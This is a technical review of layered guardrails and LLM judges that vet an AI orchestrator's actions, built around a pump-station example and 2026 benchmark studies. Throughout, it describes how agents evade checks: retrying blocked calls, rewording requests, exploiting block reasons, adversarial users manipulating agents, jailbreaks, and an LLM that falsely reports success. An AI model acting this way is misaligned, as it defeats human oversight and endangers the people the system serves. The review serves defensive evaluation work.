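Sometimes several checks can all detect the same fault. If check $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of bad cases and falsely blocks a share $f_i$ of sound ones, and the errors are independent, then

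$$P(\text{miss}) = \prod_i m_i, \qquad P(\text{false block}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i).$$

If three checks each catch 90 percent of the cases with a given fault, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 percent. If they all miss the same cases, they miss 10 percent, and two of the checks are unnecessary. Three checks that each wrongly block 2 percent of sound cases together block 5.9 percent if their errors are independent, but only 2 percent if they all block the same cases.

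A joint miss rate of 0.1 percent is also hard to confirm by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher, an engineer would need about 3,000 bad cases with no joint misses. If the orchestrator makes one request a minute and one in 1,000 is bad, collecting those cases would take nearly six years.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested stacked checks on 560 actions that a guardrail should block, such as commands that expose credentials. A rule layer of 174 text patterns missed 13.4 percent of the actions, and an LLM judge missed 10.5 percent. Only 1.3 percent got past both, close to the 1.4 percent predicted by multiplying the two miss rates. With two LLM judges that each missed 10.5 percent, 5.2 percent got past both, almost five times the predicted 1.1 percent.

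Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges were worth 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge about 2.1. Using judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

This is decent evidence for pairing rules with a judge, but it has limits. The test found no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges', though there were too few joint misses to rule one out. On a set of actions that included cloud administration, which the rules covered poorly, the rules alone missed 52.9 percent. At that rate, adding them to a judge would remove only about half of the judge's misses. On risky shell scripts collected by another team, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was roughly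 midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. Nobody in the experiment tried to evade the checks.

A check's own accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the stack. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud systems, the layer's miss rate fell from 13.4 to 10.0 percent. But any three of the four judges would have stopped every bad action that the new rules caught.

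The miss rate also depends on whether a person handles the actions a judge refers for review. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if someone handles those referrals, and 9.8 percent if a referral counts as a miss. A station with no operator on duty at night should use the higher figure for those hours.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Even an accurate check is mostly wrong when it blocks something, if bad cases are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of bad cases, $c$ the share of them that the check catches and $f$ its false-block rate. Then

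$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{block}) = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 1 request in 1,000 is bad, a check that catches 90 percent of bad requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of sound ones will block 90 bad requests and 1,998 sound ones out of 100,000. About 4 percent of its blocks are therefore correct.

This problem is hard to see in tests with many bad cases. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2 percent, only 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct. For 1 attack in 1,000, the formula above gives 0.4 percent.

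How the software combines two verdicts makes a large difference. Take two independent checks, each of which catches 90 percent and falsely blocks 2 percent:

| The software blocks if | Misses | False blocks | Correct blocks at 1 bad case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either check objects | 1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Both checks object | 19% | 0.04% | 67% |

Blocking an action when either check objects suits a restart that could wreck the motor. Blocking only when both object is better for something like an inspection order, where a mistake means a wasted visit.

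### Retries

Suppose an LLM judge has a 5 percent chance of missing a certain bad action, and each attempt is independent of the others. If the orchestrator asks $k$ times, the action gets through with probability

$$1 - 0.95^k,$$

which is 23 percent for five attempts. A cap helps. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, allows at most three proposals for the same situation, and three attempts would reduce the figure to 14 percent.

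Repeated verdicts on the same input are usually not independent, though. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1 percent of them. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found somewhat less consistency when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers. Although the settings minimised randomness, its ten verdicts were unanimous on only 40 of 50 items. A judge that always repeated itself would let 5 percent of bad actions through at the first attempt and none later. For an unchanged request, the true figure after five attempts therefore probably lies between 5 and 23 percent. (Both experiments concerned judgments of text or past behaviour, so a judge of proposed actions may be more or less consistent.)

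An orchestrator can also reword its justification, which gives the judge a new input and another chance to err. A fixed rule would return the same verdict if only the justification changed, but the orchestrator may change the request itself. After a denied shutdown, it might ask to slow the pump to 40 percent, and a rule that covers only shutdowns would allow it.

*MENTOR* (2026), which tests guardrails for tool-using agents, describes agents that repeated a blocked call or tried other blocked calls until they used up their budget. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. For a cap on retries to work, the software should count attempts by pump and intended effect rather than by the exact wording of the call.

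A check can also block a legitimate retry. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, describes a case where a customer confirmed a flight booking and the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The agent silently tried again, but the failed attempt had used up the confirmation, so the check blocked the booking. The paper defends treating the retry as a new decision, since the second request may differ from what the customer approved. At the pump station, the software could restore a single-use approval if the new command is identical to the failed one and the controller confirms that the failed command had no effect.

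### How layers interfere with each other

Layers can also cause harm together when each works as its designer intended.

**A cooldown can prolong a false shutdown.** Technicians restart pump 1 at 9:50 after maintenance. At 10:00 a loose cable produces a vibration reading of 45 mm/s, which is within range. Both models predict failure and the standby pump is ready, so the orchestrator shuts pump 1 down. At 10:05 the standby pump breaks. Pump 1 still works, but its cooldown requires 30 minutes between starts, so it can't restart until 10:20 and the town has no water for 15 minutes. Requiring three high readings in a row before a shutdown would have prevented this. Shortening the cooldown would be a poor fix because the cooldown protects the motor.

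**Abstention during an emergency.** Suppose a pump bearing loses its oil and heats up by 12 °C in a minute. The rate-of-change check allows only 5 °C per minute, so it rejects the reading as implausible. Without a temperature, the models return no prediction and the agreement check returns no verdict. If the rules permit a shutdown only when the models agree on a prediction, the pump keeps running, even though only a shutdown would save it. A thermal switch on the bearing that cuts the power without going through the pipeline avoids this. Repeated rejections should also alert the operator, since they mean either a broken sensor or a real emergency.

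**Altered inputs can make both models agree.** Suppose a wiring fault makes the temperature sensor report 900 °C. The models have never received such a value, so model A might return 0.99 and model B 0.35, and the agreement check stops the process. If the software first clamps the reading to 150 °C, the models might return 0.97 and 0.93 and pass the check. If the software instead fills in the last valid reading of 60 °C, the models also agree, but on a low risk, even if the bearing is overheating. The agreement check should therefore return "no verdict" when a prediction depends on an altered input.

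**One faulty source for every layer.** At the station, a single gateway may supply the sensor readings, the standby pump's status and the log of start times. If the gateway freezes, all three keep their last values. The readings look normal, the models agree, the standby rule finds a ready pump and the cooldown finds no recent restart. If the shared source is faulty in a share $s$ of bad cases, and the checks are otherwise independent, the joint miss rate is

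$$P(\text{miss}) = s + (1-s)\prod_i m_i.$$

If three checks each miss 10 percent of bad cases, and a shared fault defeats all three in 1 percent of bad cases, the stack misses 1.1 percent, eleven times the rate without the shared fault. A fourth check that reads the same gateway would barely lower that rate. Adding a second route for the most important signal, such as the standby pump's status, would help much more.

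A rule can block the action needed to satisfy it. *NOMOS* extracted a rule from a shop's policy that blocked certain tools, including the ones that identify the customer, until the customer had been identified. No customer could have been identified, so the tools would have stayed blocked. A repair step removed the identification tools from the rule before it was used. The pump station would have the same deadlock if a rule blocked every command after a fault until an inspection was complete, including the command that orders the inspection.

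How stacked checks interact sometimes depends on which LLM runs the pipeline. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), a simulation of control rooms under attack, the same set of guardrails made attacks less successful against one LLM and more successful against another.

### Cheap checks first

Ordinary code usually takes milliseconds and an LLM judge may take seconds, so it seems natural to run the code first and the judge last. The time saved depends on how many requests the code can settle without the judge. Suppose the code takes 1 millisecond, the judge takes 2 seconds, and the code stops 2 percent of requests. If every other request goes to the judge, the average check takes about 1.96 seconds, 2 percent less than using the judge alone.

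Stacking the checks saves a lot of time only if the rules can also approve requests. If they send just the doubtful 5 percent to the judge, the average time falls to about 0.1 seconds. But then the judge never sees the bad requests that the rules approved, so the stack misses at least as many as the rules do alone. It is safer to choose which requests skip the judge based on the harm a mistake would cause. Sensor queries can skip it because a mistake there is harmless, while every restart goes to the judge.

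Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe a system for LLM agents with six layers in order of cost:

1. Code sorts the action into a domain, such as finance or code changes, and looks up how much freedom the agent has there.
2. Fixed rules search for forbidden words, patterns or tools.
3. A similarity search compares the action with known bad examples.
4. Database queries check for approvals and evidence.
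5. The software adds any triggered rules to the agent's context.
6. An LLM judges what remains in doubt.

The system takes the stricter of the domain's setting and the result of the later safety checks, so a check can only add oversight. At medium strictness, it calls the LLM only if all the earlier checks have flagged the action. The LLM therefore cannot catch a bad action that those checks passed. Three warnings within five turns switch the system to strict mode, which uses the LLM in more cases.

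Lupascu and Lupascu ran more than 2,200 software tests, which confirmed, for example, that a blocked tool call does not run and that the software returns a stored verdict within 5 milliseconds. The tests did not measure how many bad actions the layers miss or how many sound ones they block, and Lupascu and Lupascu acknowledge that their evaluation covers the architecture rather than results on real tasks. They also state that rules placed in the agent's context work in about 95 percent of cases, but give no data for this figure. At a pump station, reusing a stored verdict would bypass the standby rule if the software stored "shutdown allowed" while the standby pump was ready and that pump later failed.

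*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar order to check an agent that processes invoices. Code first tests whether the agent took each value from the right source and whether it skipped any required step. An LLM extracts the rules from a written rulebook once, and the software stores them until the rulebook changes. Finally, an LLM compares each case with the rules. If it finds a violation, the system runs the comparison twice more and reports the violation only if all three runs find it.

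The paper claims that this triple check dramatically reduces false positives, but reports no measurement. If each run caught 90 percent of violations and the runs were independent, the system would report only 73 percent of them. If the runs always agreed, the second and third would change nothing. The later runs start only when the first finds a violation, so they cannot catch one that it missed. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues provide a working implementation with software tests for invoices only, and leave measuring cost savings to future work.

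Fixed rules can also be a bad first filter. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, a guard with fixed patterns caught 86 percent of rogue behaviour but also flagged 78 percent of sound behaviour. An LLM judge caught 95.4 percent and falsely flagged 5.6 percent. At a rogue rate of 8.1 percent, 60 percent of the judge's alerts were correct, compared with 8.9 percent of the fixed guard's. If such a guard ran first and could block requests, most sound ones would never reach the better check. The pump's standby rule is less prone to this problem because it tests a definite state instead of searching text for suspicious patterns.

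### Choosing thresholds by cost

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes a trade-off among misses, false blocks and delay. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests defences for agents that use tools, shows why delays and false blocks need to be weighed separately. In 1,242 harmless episodes, a guard that enforced a checklist stopped 322 authorised calls. It let 175 of them through later, once a step such as a confirmation was complete. The other 147 calls, spread across 101 episodes, never ran, and 100 of those episodes failed.

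If a setting produces $M$ misses, $F$ false blocks and $D$ delays, its total cost is

$$C = M\,C_M + F\,C_F + D\,C_D,$$

where $C_M$, $C_F$ and $C_D$ are the costs of one of each. Consider an operator with many pump stations and 100,000 requests a year, of which 100 are bad. A miss costs €20,000 on average, a false block €100 and a delay €10. Tests of the whole stack at three settings give these invented results:

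| Setting | Misses | False blocks | Delays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 | 100 | 500 | €615,000 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | €320,000 |
| Strict | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | €640,000 |

The medium setting costs the least overall, although only 90 of its 1,090 blocks (8 percent) are correct. It prevents 20 more misses than the loose setting, which saves €400,000 but adds €105,000 in false blocks and delays. The strict setting prevents another 8 misses, which saves €160,000 but adds €480,000 in costs.

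The operator doesn't need to know the exact cost of a miss, because Medium remains the best choice for any cost between €5,250 and €60,000. The miss counts are less certain because they come from few bad cases. A stack that catches all 20 bad requests in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 percent.

The best setting also depends on how often the orchestrator makes mistakes. If a better LLM made 10 bad requests a year instead of 100, and the checks caught the same share of them, the loose setting would cost about €75,000 and the medium one €140,000.

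## Benchmark experiments with rules switched on and off

The miss and false-block rates in the pump station examples are invented. Several experiments have measured such effects by giving an LLM agent the same tasks with and without a guardrail. They cover rules on actions fairly well, but none tests agreement between predictive models.

### How many rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of LLM agents and found that 61 percent have no stated requirements. Another 24 percent have only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven contain requirements that someone could verify from a record of the agent's actions. Five of the seven apply their rules to every task, and all five test agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings.

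The group then examined which requirements in three benchmarks ordinary code could enforce. τ²-Bench simulates airline customer service, and CAR-bench a voice assistant in a car. MedAgentBench, in which an agent works with electronic medical records, had no such requirements, so the group used LLMs to write them. Fifty came from a description of the agent's job and tools, and 38 from an automated hazard analysis without expert judgment.

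| Benchmark | Requirements in scope | Enforceable in code | Share of the enforceable ones covered by API validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 47% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | |

*API validation* means that code checks a tool call before it runs, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The pump station's standby rule is another example. API validation and other simple methods, such as fixed formats and hard-coded confirmation steps, cover 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The other five, all in MedAgentBench, need temporal logic, which constrains the order of tool calls, or information-flow control, which tracks where data may go.

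The 33 requirements that code could not enforce concern the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. An operator can sometimes replace such a rule with a more precise one. The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but a customer who asks for "some money back" would then get nothing. At the pump station, an operator could replace "restart only if the bearing sounds normal" with "restart only if vibration stayed below 5 mm/s in the last test run". Code can test the second rule, but a bearing may pass it and still sound wrong to a technician.

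### The same tasks with and without guardrails

Hong and colleagues next ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the benchmarks, with another LLM playing the user. The agent's instructions contained the full policy in every run. In one condition, the tools also rejected any call that broke the rules, while in the other, the software only recorded those calls.

Recording violations was difficult because some rules need information that the original tool call lacks. To test whether a ticket belongs to the customer, the cancellation tool needs a user ID. If the group had simply added this field, it could have reminded the agent to check the customer's identity and so changed the behaviour they wanted to measure. They used a replay instead:

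1. The agent calls the original tool, for example to cancel a ticket.
2. The software pauses the run and goes back to the moment before the call.
3. It offers the LLM the same tool with the extra field and asks for a decision again.
4. If the LLM repeats the call and fills in the field, the software tests the rule and records the result.
5. The software discards the replay and continues the run with the original call.

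If the LLM cannot fill in the field, the software records a violation. If the LLM makes a different call, the software tries up to five times and then records the result as unknown. The method therefore counts a cancellation as a violation if the agent never learned the user ID, even if the ticket belonged to that customer.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Violations without guardrails | Unknown | Task success without | Task success with |
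|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 0% | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 10% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | Not applicable | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, general web requests | 300 | 39% | 9.7% | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5, eight specific tools | 300 | 23% | 0.3% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial MedAgentBench, general web requests | 50 | 78% | 4% | Not measured | Not measured |
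| Adversarial MedAgentBench, eight specific tools | 50 | 62% | 4% | Not measured | Not measured |

With guardrails, the violation rate was 0 percent in every test. In the adversarial tasks, the simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a particular rule, and without guardrails it succeeded in most cases.

The gains in task success are less certain. On τ²-Bench, GPT-4o completed six more tasks with the guardrails and GPT-5 completed one more, but chance could explain both gains (p = 0.18 and p = 1.00). The gain of 13 tasks on CAR-bench is statistically significant. On MedAgentBench, replacing general web requests with eight specific tools reduced violations from 39 to 23 percent before any guardrail ran, but lowered task success from 0.64 to 0.59. Adding the guardrails raised success to 0.67, a significant gain over the eight tools alone but not over the general requests (p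 = 0.27).

These results are good evidence that rules of this kind don't make an agent much less useful, but weaker evidence that they make it more useful. Each benchmark run cost about $80, which limited the number of repetitions. Both models are also now out of date. GPT-5 broke far fewer rules than GPT-4o on the same tasks, so a current model might break even fewer.

### Why violations fell to exactly zero

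The zero violation counts with the guardrail on follow from its design, not from measurement. The guardrail rejects every call that would count as a violation, so Hong and colleagues counted violations only in the runs without it. If the code implements a rule incorrectly, it neither blocks nor counts the bad calls that the error lets through. Suppose the pump station's standby rule accepts any pump whose status is "ready", including one with a closed outlet valve. An experiment that used this rule to count violations would report none even when the standby pump could not supply the town with water.

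CAR-bench's own score for following the policy, a partly independent measure that relies in part on an LLM judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the guardrails. The remaining gap could come from the one requirement that code couldn't enforce or from errors by the judge.

The zeros also apply only to the 82 of 126 in-scope requirements that the group put into code. These were the 42 enforceable rules in τ²-Bench, the 17 in CAR-bench and 23 of the 34 in MedAgentBench. Ten of the omitted medical rules needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The benchmarks also supplied the rules in advance, whereas the operator of a pump station must work out which rules the station needs.

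Few of the rules concern timing, so the experiment provides little evidence about cooldowns. Hong and colleagues' example of a temporal rule blocks all other tools until the customer has logged in, which sets an order but no minimum wait. An agent also has little reason to repeat an action half an hour later when the task is a single conversation.

### Threats that nobody listed

Rules did much worse in a test that Yang (2026) ran for *AgentTrust*, a system that checks an agent's shell commands, database queries and other actions before they are carried out. The system allows each action, warns about it, sends it to a person for review, or blocks it. Yang compared 170 rules with several LLM judges on two sets of actions. One contains 630 actions of the kinds the rules were written for. The other contains 189 actions that Yang collected independently of the rules, and a second annotator labelled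 these without seeing the first labels.

| Check | Correct on the 630 familiar actions | Correct on the 189 new actions | False alarms on the new actions | Misses on the new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 95.4% | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules plus a cloud rule pack | Not reported | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
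| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |

A verdict is correct only if it matches the label exactly, so a warning about an action labeled "block" counts as wrong. A false alarm is any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action. A miss is a verdict of "allow" or "warn" on a dangerous action.

The rules did better than every judge on familiar actions but worse than every judge on new ones. The gap on new actions is too large to be due to chance. The differences among the three best judges could be due to chance, because with 189 actions each figure is uncertain by about five percentage points.

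Yang explains the gap by distinguishing two types of threat. In a *lexical* threat, the danger is visible in the text, as in a command that deletes an entire file system. In a *semantic* threat, a harmless and a harmful action look alike. For example, an agent may use the same command to read a stored password whether it is fixing a faulty program or stealing the password. A rule that tests only the text must block both uses or allow both.

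To test whether more rules would help, Yang wrote additional rules for cloud systems, using development data from the same kinds of threat. Accuracy rose only from 48 to 56 percent. Results for semantic threats were mixed, although Yang claims that the new rules did nothing for them. Accuracy stayed the same in three of the five categories that Yang labels semantic, but rose from 52 to 65 percent for network traffic and from 36 to 48 percent for software deployment.

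The data also don't fully support two of Yang's claims about the judges. The paper says four judges were 83.6 to 85.2 percent accurate, but only three were in that range, and Haiku scored 75.7 percent. Yang also argues that a stronger judge gives fewer false alarms but doesn't catch more threats. But on the new actions, Haiku raised no false alarms and missed five times as many dangerous actions as Sonnet.

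An LLM judge cannot tell two identical commands apart either if it receives only the commands. It needs context, such as the original task or the destination of the data. Code can use context too, if someone has decided which facts matter and made them available.

This difference explains most of the contrast with the Carnegie Mellon experiment. An airline agent has a few tools with structured arguments, and its rules check definite facts in a database. Yang's agent can write almost any command, and its rules have to detect danger from the wording. Hong and colleagues measured whether code can enforce rules that somebody has listed, which it can do reliably, while Yang tested it on threats that nobody had listed in that form, which it detects badly.

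The pump station is more like the airline, because its orchestrator has only a handful of commands and the operator can write conditions for each. But even a narrow tool can have a free-text field. The orchestrator might order an inspection, which the rules permit, and add a note telling the technician to disconnect the bearing's thermal switch. The order has a valid pump number and stays within the daily quota, so only a check of the note's meaning could stop it.

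Combining rules with a judge can help or hurt, depending on which check makes the final decision. In one of Yang's designs, the judge could make the rules' verdict stricter but never more lenient. On familiar actions, this raised accuracy from 95.4 to 98.3 percent and cut misses from 6.1 to 0.9 percent, with no extra false alarms. On the new actions, accuracy was about 78 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the judge alone, because the judge couldn't correct the rules' false alarms. Yang therefore recommends letting the judge decide on unfamiliar actions. That would be a poor choice for a rule that protects the water supply, because a persuasive justification from the orchestrator could lead the judge to override it.

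### Feedback after a block

Hong and colleagues suggest that their guardrails sometimes improved task success because each rejected call came with a reason, so the agent could correct the call or choose a permitted alternative instead of finishing with a wrong result. They based this explanation on records of the runs and did not test it separately.

Naik and colleagues built their guardrails around this kind of feedback. They tested LLM agents on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Three guardrails examined each proposed tool call at the same time:

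- Argument validation tests whether the arguments fit the tool's schema and the context.
- The tool coverage check looks for a required call that the agent skipped, such as checking a calendar for conflicts before adding a meeting.
- The relevance and cost check looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

If any of them objected, the agent received their combined comments and could revise its plan up to twice.

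Without guardrails, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With them, it passed 30 of the scenarios it had failed and failed 2 that it had passed, which raised the success rate from 74.0 to 78.8 percent. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since an LLM may succeed on a second attempt even without guardrails. But chance would also have turned successes into failures, and that happened in only two scenarios.

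Naik and colleagues report a 0.5 percent "false positive rate", which is the share of successes that became failures (2 out of 429), not the rate of false blocks. If a guardrail blocked a sound call but the agent completed the task another way, the scenario still counted as a success. A needless block that delays an email assistant by a few seconds could also delay an urgent pump shutdown.

The guardrails left 121 of the 151 failures unresolved, perhaps partly because they run only when the agent proposes a tool call. Skipped calls made up 46 percent of this agent's failures, and the guardrails have nothing to check when an agent goes straight to its final answer. At the pump station, similar guardrails wouldn't detect the failure if the orchestrator should have ordered an inspection but did nothing.

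Naik and colleagues describe their three guardrails as rule-based, but all three rely on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the judgment. The same model generated the scenarios and graded the results. Its grades matched those of human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases, so they are reasonable overall. Still, if the model misinterprets a task, it may steer the agent towards a wrong answer as a guardrail and then accept that answer as the grader.

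The guardrails raised scores more than safety instructions in the prompt did. For Opus 4.5, such instructions raised the average score by 0.4 points, and for GPT-5.2 Pro they lowered it by 0.3. The guardrails improved the scores of all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. All three guardrails ran together, so the experiment doesn't show which ones helped.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) reports a smaller test on business software shared by several organisations. With all its safety layers on, the system completed 23 of 25 tasks and carried out no unsafe action. With several layers disabled, it completed 17. Sohail and Haider attribute the difference to feedback. The full system returned a description of what was wrong with a request, whereas the reduced one returned generic errors, after which the LLM repeated the request or reported a success that hadn't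 happened. With so few trials, a difference of six tasks is only suggestive.

The reduced system also changed the wrong record twice. The remaining checks accepted the change because the user had permission to make it and the request had the correct form. The full system asks the user to choose between similar records and to confirm the change. A pump station with two pumps needs the same protection because a valid command can specify the wrong pump.

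None of these experiments compares a block that gives a reason with the same block without one. That comparison would test the effect of feedback directly. In a pump station test, for example, blocked actions could return only "denied" in one group of runs and "denied: standby pump not ready" in another. The second message is probably more useful, but the test should also measure how often the orchestrator uses the reason to get around the rule.

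### Protection against usefulness

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* reaches a less favourable conclusion than Hong and colleagues do. It argues that any attempt to let fewer harmful items through must block more harmless ones, make the output less useful or take longer. The experiment tested text filters rather than rules on tool calls. The filters were commercial services, small trained classifiers, and LLMs given a short instruction, a detailed one, or a detailed one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

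Each filter sorted prompts from ten datasets, five with attacks and five with mostly harmless material. The score is a weighted *F1*, which combines the share of items of a given kind that the filter finds with the share of its verdicts of that kind that are correct. A perfect filter scores 1. The table gives six filters' scores on four of the datasets.

| Filter | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Ordinary prompts | Generated attacks | Proven jailbreaks | Average delay on attacks |
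|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.07 s |
| Bedrock | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 0.20 s |
| Enkrypt | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 0.05 s |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 0.975 | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.903 | 1.04 s |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 4.82 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.988 | 8.59 s |

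(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around an LLM's safety training.)

F1 can make a high rate of false blocks look small. If every prompt in a dataset is harmless, all the "harmless" verdicts are correct, and a filter that passes a share $r$ of the prompts scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \quad\text{so}\quad r = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

On that assumption, Claude's score of 0.857 means it blocked 25 percent of the harmless prompts that look harmful, while GPT-4o with the short instruction blocked about 5 percent. Bedrock's score of 0.112 means it passed only 6 percent of the ordinary prompts.

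On the four datasets in the table, Azure and Bedrock fit the claimed trade-off. Azure blocked almost no prompts, harmful or harmless, although it scored much better on two other sets of attacks (0.773 and 0.816). Bedrock blocked most attacks but also most ordinary prompts. With reasoning, GPT-4o detected more attacks, but it also blocked more harmless prompts and took more than four times as long.

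A poorly designed filter can improve on one measure without losing much on the others. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received a detailed instruction instead of a short one, its score on proven jailbreaks rose from 0.823 to 0.915 and its score on generated attacks from 0.925 to 0.967. Its score on harmless prompts that look harmful fell only from 0.963 to 0.957, and on another dataset of this kind it rose slightly. The trade-off between catching attacks and allowing harmless prompts is strict only when an engineer moves the threshold of a fixed filter.

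The paper comes from Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters that did well. The LLMs are also several generations old, so their scores and delays are a poor guide to current products.

A text filter, like Yang's rules, must infer harm from wording, and a medical question can resemble a request for poison. An airline rule instead tests a fact, such as whether the customer has already taken the flight. If the customer has, a refund breaks the policy, and blocking it helps the agent reach the outcome that the benchmark counts as correct. Protection and usefulness can therefore improve together in the experiment by Hong and colleagues. The two conflict again when a rule only roughly matches what the operator wants. At the pump station, a ban on all daytime shutdowns would protect the water supply, but it would also wreck a pump whose bearing seized at noon, because the pump would have to keep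 running.

### Removing layers one at a time

An *ablation* removes part of a system to measure what that part contributes. No published experiment appears to ablate input validation, prediction agreement and rules on actions in the same pipeline. The closest experiments remove other combinations of checks.

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an orchestrator for a simulation of the Greek electricity grid. Code around the LLM allows only listed tools, limits the number of steps, requires an operator's approval for actions with side effects, and inserts every number in the answer directly from the calculations. These four rules held in all 1,416 runs with four LLMs and added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. Without this code, the LLM carried out the action in all 45 runs that required approval, and the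 calculations supported the numbers in only 39.2 percent of its answers.

This is the nearest match to the pump station, since the LLM calls numerical models and can then act. It shows that the LLM did not reliably stay within these limits by itself. But none of the four rules compares two predictions, and removing the whole layer at once doesn't show what each part contributes.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) reports the effects of separate guardrail layers on attacks against groups of LLM agents. Without guardrails, 27.1 percent of attacks succeeded. Fixed checks on message routing, format and permitted capabilities lowered this only to 26.4 percent. Guardrails on the individual agents lowered it to 7.8 percent, and adding checks on the topics of messages reduced it to 5.1 percent. In one case, a request to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The agent's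 guardrail and the fixed checks let it through, but the topic check stopped it.

The fixed checks can stop only attacks that break a rule on routing, format or capability, and few attacks in these benchmarks seem to have done so. Their small effect here therefore doesn't mean that such checks are useless in general. An ablation measures a layer's value only for the faults in the test, so a range check would also appear useless in a test with no sensor faults.

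A proper test at the pump station would need all eight combinations of the three layers, from none to all. Suppose 100 readings arrive in the wrong unit, and input validation and prediction agreement each catch the same 90. If an experiment removed only one layer at a time, each of these two would seem unnecessary because the other would still catch the 90, even though removing both would let all 100 through.

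The experiment could work as follows:

1. Simulate the pumps, the sensors and the water supply over many weeks, with two trained models that predict failures.
2. Insert known faults, including wrong units, slow sensor drift, errors by one model, errors that both models share, and harmful commands. Leave most of the time free of faults, so that false blocks are visible.
3. Run the same faults through all eight combinations, with several repetitions because the orchestrator's choices vary.
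4. Measure hours without water, damaged motors and needless shutdowns in the simulator, instead of counting blocked calls.

The fourth step avoids the problem with the zeros in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, because a motor burns out in the simulator whether or not a rule recognises the danger. It also reveals harm a layer causes, such as a cooldown that delays a restart.

Each combination of rules would need about 430 independent faults of the same type to distinguish a miss rate of 10 percent from one of 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. Testing every combination on the same faults could reduce this number.

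Cooldowns make the comparison harder. Once a cooldown blocks a restart in one run but not in the other, the pumps in the two runs are in different states, and every later request may differ. The researchers would therefore have to compare whole weeks of operation rather than individual requests, and start each simulated week from the same state in both runs.

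## Experiments in which a forecast vets the action

A rule can confirm that an action is permitted, but not that it will help. At the pump station, the orchestrator may slow the pump to 80 percent of its speed as the rules allow, and the bearing may still overheat half an hour later. Some systems therefore estimate the result of each proposed action before the software carries it out. (An agreement check compares two predictions for the same case, whereas this method compares what would follow from different actions.)

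### How the method works

1. The software forecasts what will happen if nobody acts.
2. If the forecast crosses a danger threshold, the orchestrator proposes several actions.
3. Fixed rules discard the proposals that lie outside the permitted limits.
4. The software estimates the result of each remaining action.
5. It carries out the action with the best estimate, but only if that estimate beats doing nothing.

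Suppose the bearing would reach 118 °C within the hour at the pump's current speed, 104 °C at 80 percent speed and 96 °C at 60 percent. A system that scores only the temperature would choose 60 percent, or 40 percent if the orchestrator proposed it, because the score ignores the reduced water flow.

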